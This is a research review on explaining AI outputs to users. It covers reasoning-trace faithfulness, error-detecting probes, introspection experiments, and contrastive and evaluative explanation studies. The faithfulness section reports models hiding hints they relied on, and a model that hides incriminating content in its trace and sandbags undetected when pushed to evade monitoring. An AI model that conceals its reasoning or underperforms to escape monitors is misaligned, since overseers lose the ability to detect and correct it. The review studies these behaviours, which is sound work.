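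AI checkers had the same difficulty, but more specific instructions helped. When asked a general question about errors, a model found 31% of the omissions. When the question listed types of error, the model found 79%, with no more false alarms on intact chains. Asking only about omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50%. Asking readers what the argument leaves out might also help them, though Park and colleagues did not test this with people.

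### Making long traces easier to follow

The flawed chains in that experiment were short, but real traces can be long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which one small reasoning model averages more than 15,000 tokens, or pieces of text, on mathematics questions. Reading that much can easily take more effort than solving the problem.

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a system that makes reasoning traces easier to navigate. A language model divides each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and summarises each phase. The user sees the phases as blocks or along a timeline and can open any of them to read the original text. In the researchers' study, 18 people each reviewed three traces from DeepSeek R1, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline.

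The displays helped people understand what the model had written. Participants' descriptions of the model's strategy scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1 with plain text. Most also found the displays easier to use. Participants' estimates of how much of the trace was checking were off by a median of 0.3 points with the displays and 14.6 with plain text, but the displays showed that share directly.

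This does not show that the displays help people judge answers. Participants judged correctness accurately in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 of 18 with blocks and 16 of 18 with the timeline, so the study could not detect an improvement. The problems were so easy that people hardly needed the trace. In one, a girl sells 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. Each person also made only one judgment per display, too few to measure whether their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

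In interviews, several participants said they became more confident because they could see how the model had reached its result. A clear display of a wrong argument might raise confidence just as much, but the study could not measure this risk. The model's repeated checking of its work, which took up 65% of the steps in one trace and 88% in another, made some participants doubt the answer, while most described the opposite reaction. To know which reaction was justified, users would need to know whether repeated checking is more common before right answers or wrong ones, and the study's three problems were too few and too easy to show that.

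### Testing whether a trace is faithful

None of these experiments measured faithfulness. Researchers can't yet fully read the computation behind a trace, so they can't simply compare the two. Instead, they change something and observe what happens to the answer and the trace.

One way to test whether a reasoning trace is faithful is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the question also mentions that a professor favours C. Because the hint changed the answer, a faithful trace should mention it rather than give only scientific reasons for C. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports experiments of this kind, in which models did not always mention the hints they had used.

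Users can give such hints without meaning to. Someone who asks "I think it's C, is that right?" may receive an argument for C that looks independent of their suggestion. They might then become more confident because the AI agrees, even though their suggestion caused it to agree.

Other tests change the trace itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the trace short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after researchers corrupt a step, it probably did not depend on that step. Researchers can also ask a model contradictory questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) counts it as a sign of unfaithfulness when the model gives the same answer to both and justifies each with different reasoning. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another,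 and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. Each trace could look sensible alone, so a reader would have to see both to notice the problem.

Reasoning models do better on these tests than ordinary language models, but not perfectly. An earlier comparison summarised in *Lie to Me* found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though it used only one type of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found reasoning models more faithful, but still not entirely so. All such tests can detect only the influences that researchers thought to test, so a trace that mentions a planted hint may still omit something else.

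Progress may not continue. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that it was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect what it is doing, especially misbehaviour, from its trace or other output. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Monitorability differs from faithfulness, since a trace can appear faithful but still omit facts an observer needs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can better control what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

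OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The decline therefore doesn't show that Astra's everyday explanations mislead users. But Astra uses looped transformers, which can run the same internal layers repeatedly before writing anything. Some experts told Fortune (2026) they worry that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps.

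### Faithful mistakes and unfaithful proofs

Faithfulness is neither sufficient nor always necessary for judging a single answer. Suppose a model is told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. It subtracts the dollar from $1.10, concludes that the ball costs 10 cents, and writes exactly that in its trace. The trace is faithful, but it will probably reassure readers, because most people make the same mistake. Knowing that the model really took a step doesn't help a reader who can't see what is wrong with it.

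Suppose another model gives the right answer, 5 cents, only because the puzzle appeared in its training data. Afterwards it writes that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10 together and differ by a dollar. Anyone can check the arithmetic and see that the answer is right, even though the text doesn't describe how the model found it.

The exam experiment contains a real example. One problem asked for the value of

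∫ x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) dx, from −π/2 to π/2

DeepSeek R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. DeepSeek V3 wrote the justification, so it could not have been a record of R1's work, but it contains a valid proof that a reader who knows calculus can check line by line. Replacing x with −x turns the factor 1/(1 + eˣ) into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) without changing the value of the integral. The two factors add up to 1, so adding the two versions of the integral eliminates them and leaves an integral that a student can solve by a standard method.

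A reader who knows less would benefit more from an easier check that appears in neither the trace nor the justification. Between −π/2 and π/2, x² cos x never exceeds 0.6, and the denominator is always greater than 1. The interval is about 3.14 wide, so the integral must be less than 0.6 × 3.14, or about 1.9. The correct option is about 0.47 and the other three are all above 4, so this check rules out every wrong option, though it reveals nothing about how R1 worked.

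Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the argument. A loan officer who receives an AI's recommendation may reasonably want to know whether the stated reasons actually influenced it. But readers can't judge faithfulness by the quality of the prose. Sharma and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, found that people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones when they saw them in isolation.

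### Should such text count as an explanation?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's written account of its own output is not really an explanation, because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. He calls such accounts "exoplanations", from "exogenous", because they come from outside that process. He warns that the illusion of seeing the model's reasoning can cause significant harm, and recommends that designers add guardrails to systems that users ask for explanations.

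The term fits justifications better than traces, since a trace can influence the answer. The tests of faithfulness nevertheless support Sarkar's caution about traces.

Both kinds of text can still provoke critical thought, as long as nobody presents them as accounts of how the model reached its answer. An objection can prompt a reader to recheck a doubtful step, and a proof can give them something to check, even if neither reflects what happened inside the network. The two-sided text in the exam experiment is a simple attempt at this. A designer could improve on it by asking for objections that point to a particular line, or for a quick test that a wrong answer would fail.

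Careful labelling may not be enough to prevent the illusion. In the exam experiment, the screen introduced each justification with "This answer may be correct because", which presents it as an argument for the answer. Participants still rated justifications highest for helping them understand how the model reached its answer. The rating question referred to "the AI reasoning", which may have encouraged them to read the argument as a record of that reasoning.

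## Reliability signals read from inside a model

A reasoning trace can omit what produced the answer, and a justification may come from a different model. Developers can also record a network's internal calculations while it writes and use them as evidence. If these calculations differ between right and wrong answers, software could warn users about a doubtful answer even when the text sounds certain. Interpretability research, which studies what these calculations represent, has produced several candidate signals. Some give only a probability of error, while others suggest what might be wrong.

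### Training a probe

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses a hidden state to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is wrong.

To build one, researchers have the model answer many questions and save the hidden state from a chosen layer and token. They mark each answer right or wrong against an answer key. They then fit the classifier, which learns a weight for every number in the hidden state, and test it on questions it has not seen. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the simplest version as a formula:

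P(wrong) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, 0.4 and −1. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, which σ converts into a 67% chance that the answer is wrong. The probe can read the hidden state before or after the model writes its answer.

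Probes can be very accurate on the kind of question they were trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three small open models on four benchmarks for hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. Probes of a single middle layer had AUCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on examples held back from training, while detectors that compare repeated answers to the same question did not exceed 0.541.

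These high scores may be inflated. The test examples came from the same benchmarks as the training examples, and a benchmark can contain accidental clues, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be longer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that such clues can make a detector look better than it is.

### What hidden states add

Li and colleagues measured how much a model's hidden states improve error detection beyond what is available without looking inside the model. They first trained an error detector on the question, the answer's text and format, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and the consistency of its answers when asked again. They then added the score from a probe of the hidden states. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each did two cybersecurity tasks. In one, they recalled catalogue identifiers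 for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response was wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | AUC without hidden states | AUC of hidden states alone | AUC with both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.029 |
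| Llama, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.060 |

The probes were most accurate on the identifier task but added almost nothing there. For Qwen, the identifiers in the response alone gave an AUC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. The probes added more on the multiple-choice questions, although Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 once the first detector could also read the model's full response.

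Such a score might still help people who see only the text, whether or not it comes from hidden states. But an accurate probe doesn't prove that a network holds information about its errors that its output lacks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because its probes detect hallucinations from the hidden states of a second model that reads the answer. The signal therefore can't be the first model's awareness of its own mistake. This method also lets outsiders check the answers of closed models, whose hidden states they can't record.

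### New subjects and rarer errors

There is less evidence that probes work on subjects outside their training data. According to Li and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that probes generalised across datasets little better than a score calculated from the model's output. Li and colleagues could not determine from their own data how well their probes would handle identifiers missing from the training data.

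A probe's warnings also become less dependable when errors are rarer, even if the probe separates right from wrong answers equally well. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so 80% of its warnings are justified. If 10 are wrong, it flags 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones, so only 31% are justified.

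*Grounding Probes* reports a similar drop in the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are justified with the share of errors caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. The probe's F1 was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of cases. In the example above, F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.44 purely because errors are rarer.

Probes may be unable to detect some errors. If a model's training data repeated a misconception, the network may process it like any true fact. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Simhi and colleagues in which models hallucinated with high certainty across a range of tasks.

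### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Like any confidence score, a probe's output does not show users why an answer is doubtful. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could supply the reason. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that are each associated with a concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They traced how these features strengthened or suppressed each other as the model produced an answer.

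When someone asks the model a question, features that favour declining to answer seem to become active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by activating the "known" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport.

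The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact, much as familiarity misleads people. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and appear to have suppressed the refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

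A feature attribution for the Karpathy answer would probably show that his name and the word "paper" had the most influence. But it would probably show the same for a correct answer, so it would give the user no reason to doubt this one. An explanation based on the mechanism could instead show that the model recognised the author but may have had no information about his papers. The user would then know which claim to doubt and could check the author list in a few seconds.

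The researchers also asked the model to do a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, and told it the answer they had got by hand. The same method showed that the model worked backwards from their answer to find an intermediate result that fit, so its agreement with them was not independent.

These case studies of individual prompts do not show how often the same patterns accompany right answers. Name recognition alone would be a poor warning of a wrong answer, since it also occurs when the model answers correctly about Jordan. The account is also incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

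### Asking a model about its own state

It would be simpler if models could report these problems themselves. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) describe two views of how people report their own thinking, either by observing their thoughts or by inferring them from their own behaviour. Inferred accounts can be useful but are often wrong. To find out whether a model's report reflects its internal state, researchers need to know that state without relying on the report.

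In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by creating the state himself. To get a pattern for a concept, he recorded a Claude model's activity when a prompt mentioned a particular word and subtracted the model's average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and identified the concept before mentioning it in any other way.

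Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. To check whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", and they did not produce more "yes" answers. Injecting random patterns led to fewer reports, 9 in 100 trials, even at a greater strength.

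Most trials still failed. In one, the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", although "ocean" was the injected concept. Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is unusual, without monitoring its own internal state. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they injected nothing into its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could also answer that they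 had been manipulated through the prompt, neither could reliably tell this apart from an injection. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so his results may reflect a more specific ability.

Other experiments suggest that models' introspective reports contain little detail. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept behind it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises their evidence as showing that the models often make up the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signs of detection in three open models, but the signal weakened in the final layers. If that is typical, reading the middle layers may reveal more than asking the model.

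An alarm that meant only "something is unusual" would be useful to a user if it sounded more often for wrong answers than for right ones, even if the model couldn't introspect in any strong sense. The injection experiments measure whether models detect planted concepts, not mistakes in their answers, so they don't test whether such an alarm would be useful.

### Reading unspoken assessments

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read concepts from a model without asking it anything. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, converts a hidden state into a list of words that the state would tend to make the model write, now or later. It calculates a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

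scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the hidden state. The matrix J estimates how a change in h would affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 varied texts, and W is the model's own matrix for converting that layer into token scores. The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers. Averaging picks out concepts the model could mention in many contexts, including concepts it does not mention in the current text.

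The lens showed signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading. When the researchers gave the model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud", which did not always appear in the model's reply. These words could give a user a specific reason for doubt.

Further experiments suggest that the model uses these concepts. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes one in which the researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", but it continued the passage in Spanish.

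That result also shows that the lens can miss some of the model's processing, because the model could continue the passage without relying on the concept the lens had found. The concepts it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, according to Dehaene and colleagues, and much routine processing happens elsewhere. An error in that processing might never appear in the lens's output. The lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single token unless researchers extend it, and its output from roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

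Anthropic invited commentary from Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of human consciousness behind the work. They welcome the findings but note differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of sustained activity that feeds back on itself. These differences matter for claims about consciousness but have little bearing on whether the word "fake" predicts an unreliable answer. More relevant here, they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, which in their theory includes detecting one's own errors. A few striking examples also can't show how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong.

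### From a signal to a usable warning

The experiments above measured how models behaved, not whether users made better decisions. Li and colleagues leave open whether better detection would bring practical benefits, which also depend on a warning's threshold, its calibration and the resources needed to produce it.

A developer who wants to warn researchers about invented references would first need to test the signal on the references these users ask for, in their fields and with the model they use. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 answers were wrong, and the probe flagged 26 answers, 8 of them wrong. If the test gave the same results, the developer could state on a label that about 31% of flagged references are wrong. Users who checked only the 26 flagged references would find eight of the ten errors. The developer would have to repeat the test after changing the model, because a probe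 works only with the hidden states of the model it was trained on.

The warning should also identify the doubtful claim. With a single score for a page of text, the user would have to search for the error, so the developer would need a signal for each reference. If the warning gives a reason, such as a familiar author whose papers the model may not know, that reason needs a separate test, because a wrong one could send users to check the author when the mistake is in the date. Researchers could suppress the "known" features across many flagged answers and see whether the model then declines to answer, as it did for Karpathy.

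The developer would then have to test the warning with users. One group could see no warning, another a percentage, and a third the percentage with the doubtful claim and the reason. A fourth could see equally detailed warnings on randomly chosen references, which would show whether the signal helps or whether any interruption makes people more careful. Researchers should record both users' confidence in each reference and whether they correct the wrong ones, because better judgments of an AI's answers don't always lead to better choices. They should also count the errors users accept in references without a warning. When Mishra and colleagues showed people that parts of an AI system agreed, people accepted more of its wrong advice. Seeing no warning could reassure users in the same way.

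## Explanations built on the user's own hypothesis

People often have an answer in mind when an AI system gives them a different one. A clinician who was about to prescribe medication B will want to know why the system recommended medication A, and in particular what is wrong with B. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil.

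An explanation that answers this fuller question is contrastive. It compares two outputs for the same input and leaves out whatever they have in common, whereas a counterfactual explanation varies the input. The comparison should help people monitor their own thinking because it shows them where they and the AI differ. But the system can produce such an explanation only if it has information about what the user was thinking or can infer it.

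### Predicting what the user would choose

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that guesses what the user would choose. Participants used it to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, but many people would probably choose resistance training.

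The researchers fitted a formula to the choices of an expert in human movement. The formula scores each exercise by how well it suits a person's fitness, goals and preferences, with a weight for each. They then fitted the same formula to the choices of 20 laypeople, which produced a second set of weights. The foil was the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scored highest with the laypeople's weights.

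The system finds reasons to prefer the AI's suggestion by scoring both exercises with the expert's weights and subtracting one set of scores from the other. Suppose pilates gets 3 points for flexibility, 1 for muscle and 2 for Natalie's preferences, while resistance training gets 0, 2 and 2. The differences are +3, −1 and 0. The explanation therefore gives flexibility as the reason to choose pilates, mentions that resistance training builds more muscle, and leaves out Natalie's preferences. GPT-4 turned these differences into prose. Users first read that "many people" would choose resistance training, then saw the AI's suggestion and the comparison.

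### More skill, but as many errors accepted

Buçinca and colleagues tested the system with 628 online workers. Each person made five choices, then 14 more, and then another five. One group worked without AI throughout. The other four had an AI's help only with the middle 14 choices, and its suggestions were right for ten of them. One of these groups saw ordinary explanations, which listed everything in favour of the AI's suggestion. The second saw the suggestion contrasted with the person's predicted choice, and the third saw it contrasted with a randomly selected exercise. The fourth group made their own choice first and then saw the suggestion contrasted with it.

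| Help with the middle 14 choices | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct choices afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 58% | 47% |

The last column measures what people had learned, taking into account how well they did on the first five choices. People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. However, they were no more accurate while the AI was helping them, getting 56% of choices right compared with 58% for those who saw ordinary explanations. People without AI got 31% of the same choices right, and accepting every AI suggestion would have got 71% right.

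Unaided skill matters because people must sometimes work without the system or notice its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues cite a company whose accountants lost skills over years of using an asset-management system, a loss that became apparent only when the company discontinued the system. They also cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which AI recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, although the explanations contained facts they could have learned. The new result suggests that people can learn from an explanation even when it comes with the answer, if the content suits them.

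The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable than the comparison between kinds of explanation. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who got fewer than 20% of their choices right, but apparently didn't apply this rule to people without AI. The final test came immediately after the practice, so it can't show whether the learning lasted.

People did not seem to notice how much they had learned, since how competent they felt at the end was unrelated to how much they had improved. Those who made their own choice first felt less competent than those who saw a contrast with the predicted choice, although the two groups' learning did not differ significantly. A person who improves without knowing it may keep deferring to an AI they could now correct. However, the questionnaire asked only about competence in general, so the experiment did not measure resolution.

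The contrastive explanations also did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When its suggestion was wrong, people with AI chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people making the same choices without it. The design made these errors hard to catch because the AI suggested the mistake that laypeople were predicted to make, and the explanation compared it with a predicted foil that was also wrong. Making people choose first did not help, though it had reduced overreliance in earlier studies with ordinary explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people find an explanation more persuasive when it addresses the weaknesses of their own answer.

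### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, regards persuasion as a general problem with contrastive explanations. They give reasons for the machine's answer and against the alternatives, so a user who prefers another option never sees the case for it. Miller compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

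His alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. It may narrow a long list to the plausible options, but it doesn't normally recommend one. The user picks a hypothesis and sees the evidence for and against it, then does the same for as many others as they like.

The proposal draws on research showing that experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly settled on a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A display that starts from the user's hypothesis would support this habit without requiring people to ignore their intuition.

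Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort than reading a recommendation.

### One skin lesion, two displays

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists scarring and occasional bleeding among the evidence for it, and a recent change of colour among the evidence against.

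One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how often a finding x occurs when a hypothesis h is true with how often it occurs when h is false:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The weight is positive if the finding supports the hypothesis, negative if it counts against the hypothesis, and zero if it does neither. Suppose the three diagnoses are equally likely before the examination. The table below uses invented figures. Each percentage is the share of patients with a given diagnosis who have the finding. The number in brackets is the ratio inside the formula, so a value above 1 supports the diagnosis.

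| Finding | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring | 20% (0.5) | 60% (3) | 20% (0.5) |
| Occasional bleeding | 40% (1) | 60% (2) | 20% (0.4) |
| Recent colour change | 80% (4) | 20% (0.4) | 20% (0.4) |

If the findings are independent within each diagnosis, multiplying the percentages in each column gives 0.064, 0.072 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 44% for melanoma, 50% for basal cell carcinoma and 6% for actinic keratosis.

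A tool that recommends a diagnosis and explains it would show "basal cell carcinoma", with scarring and bleeding as the reasons. Both reasons are sound, but a doctor who suspects melanoma because of the colour change learns nothing about her own hypothesis and has to either drop it or overrule the tool. A contrastive explanation would compare the two diagnoses and might mention the colour change, but it would still support basal cell carcinoma.

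With the evaluative display, she selects melanoma first. The colour change is strong evidence for it, scarring is evidence against it, and bleeding makes no difference. She then selects basal cell carcinoma and sees two findings for it and one against. She can now see that the case is close and that her suspicion of melanoma rests on a single finding. She asks the patient when the colour changed and arranges an urgent biopsy, which makes sense even if melanoma is slightly less likely, because melanoma is more dangerous.

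Only part of this benefit comes from withholding the recommendation. A tool that recommended basal cell carcinoma and displayed all three probabilities would also show her that the case was close, but not which finding to check again.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind, which uses an image to generate evidence for and against each possible skin cancer diagnosis.

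### A test with house prices

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but was not told which price range it referred to. A third group could select each range and see the evidence for and against it, but did not see the model's prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six.

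| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions | Brier score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.29 | 17.9 |
| Evidence without the prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.30 | 18.6 |
| Evidence for every price range | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.27 | 18.1 |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often whether it was right or wrong. Showing the evidence for every range restored most of the agreement with correct predictions without increasing agreement with wrong ones. People in this group agreed with correct predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw the prediction and 5 for those who saw only the evidence for it. The display therefore did more than reduce reliance on the model. No group saw both the prediction and the evidence for every range, so it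 is unclear whether the prediction needs to be hidden.

The Brier score measures how well people's stated probabilities matched the results. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives their answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, so lower scores are better. The group with evidence for every range scored significantly better than the others, but every group's average was worse than 0.25, the score a person would get by giving every answer a 50% chance. The score combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't measure resolution separately.

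Evaluative displays may be less useful with a more accurate model. People shown evidence for every range chose the model's prediction less often than people who saw the recommendation, by 6.6 percentage points when the prediction was right and 20.6 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the recommendation would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction picked the correct range.

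Le and colleagues had expected the evaluative display to save time, but completion times did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, since people expect the method to be slow, but the task involved only three price ranges and six facts, much less to examine than a real diagnosis. Completion time also doesn't measure effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI is more demanding and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations.

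Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing, to find out how they used the displays. Those shown evidence for every range referred to the evidence more often. Some noticed that two ranges had similar support, and either went back to the facts about the house or chose the range that seemed slightly better. The display misled them when the model was wrong but its evidence looked clear. For one house that had a high price, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, and everyone chose medium.

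Presenting both sides has also helped in fact-checking. According to Buçinca and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2024) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they read why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

### Helping users explain the AI to themselves

Evaluative AI helps people reason about the case, and the psychologists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller have applied a similar idea to reasoning about the AI itself. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) argues that people try to make sense of a system whatever its designers tell them, so designers should give them material that helps them work it out. The argument draws on education research, which has found that students learn more when they explain worked examples to themselves.

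Klein, Hoffman and Mueller developed a scorecard that ranks what a system offers by the complexity of the reasoning it supports. For a tool that diagnoses skin lesions, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the user can see |
|---|---|
| 1. Null | Only the diagnosis |
| 2. Features | The parts of the image that influenced it |
| 3. Successes | Lesions the tool diagnosed correctly |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the tool works |
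| 5. AI reasoning | How it weighed scarring against colour change |
| 6. Failures | Lesions it misdiagnosed |
| 7. Comparisons | Two similar lesions with different diagnoses, and what set them apart |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Why it misdiagnosed some lesions, such as hair covering the edge |

Mueller and colleagues expect higher levels to provide more relevant information in general, but they do not claim that a higher level always works better, and they recommend combining several. The plots that von Zahn and colleagues showed to estate agents belong at level 5, and feature attributions mostly belong at level 2. Few of the explanations that researchers have tested show the system's failures, though these would help people learn where it is unreliable. For example, a doctor who has seen the tool misdiagnose hairy skin has a specific reason to doubt its diagnosis of the next patient with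 hairy skin.

The timing of an explanation also matters, because people usually want one when something surprises them. Mueller and colleagues criticise systems that provide one every time. They cite a study of a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) give the AI a larger role in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, which sets out ten design principles for what they call Explanatory AI. They want language models to explain recommendations in a conversation, adapt to each user and draw on the knowledge of the user's profession. If a system recommends changing a dosage, a nurse would learn why the change makes medical sense instead of seeing separate scores for the patient's age and kidney function.

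Both proposals start from the user and treat explanation as interactive, but they differ in who does the explaining. Mueller and colleagues would give the nurse examples, comparisons and failures to interpret, whereas Meske and colleagues would give her a finished account in terms she knows. Meske and colleagues also put plausibility in context ahead of strict fidelity to the algorithm. That is risky when the dosage is wrong, because a plausible account could remove the nurse's doubt. They do recommend using conventional explainable AI alongside their approach when someone needs to validate the model. Their principles are based partly on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. Interviews can show what people want explained, but not whether the explanations improve their judgment.

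### Misjudging the user

A system that responds to what the user thinks can misjudge what the user thinks. Buçinca and colleagues' model of laypeople's choices correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer in 69% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. People disagreed too much for a single model to do much better.

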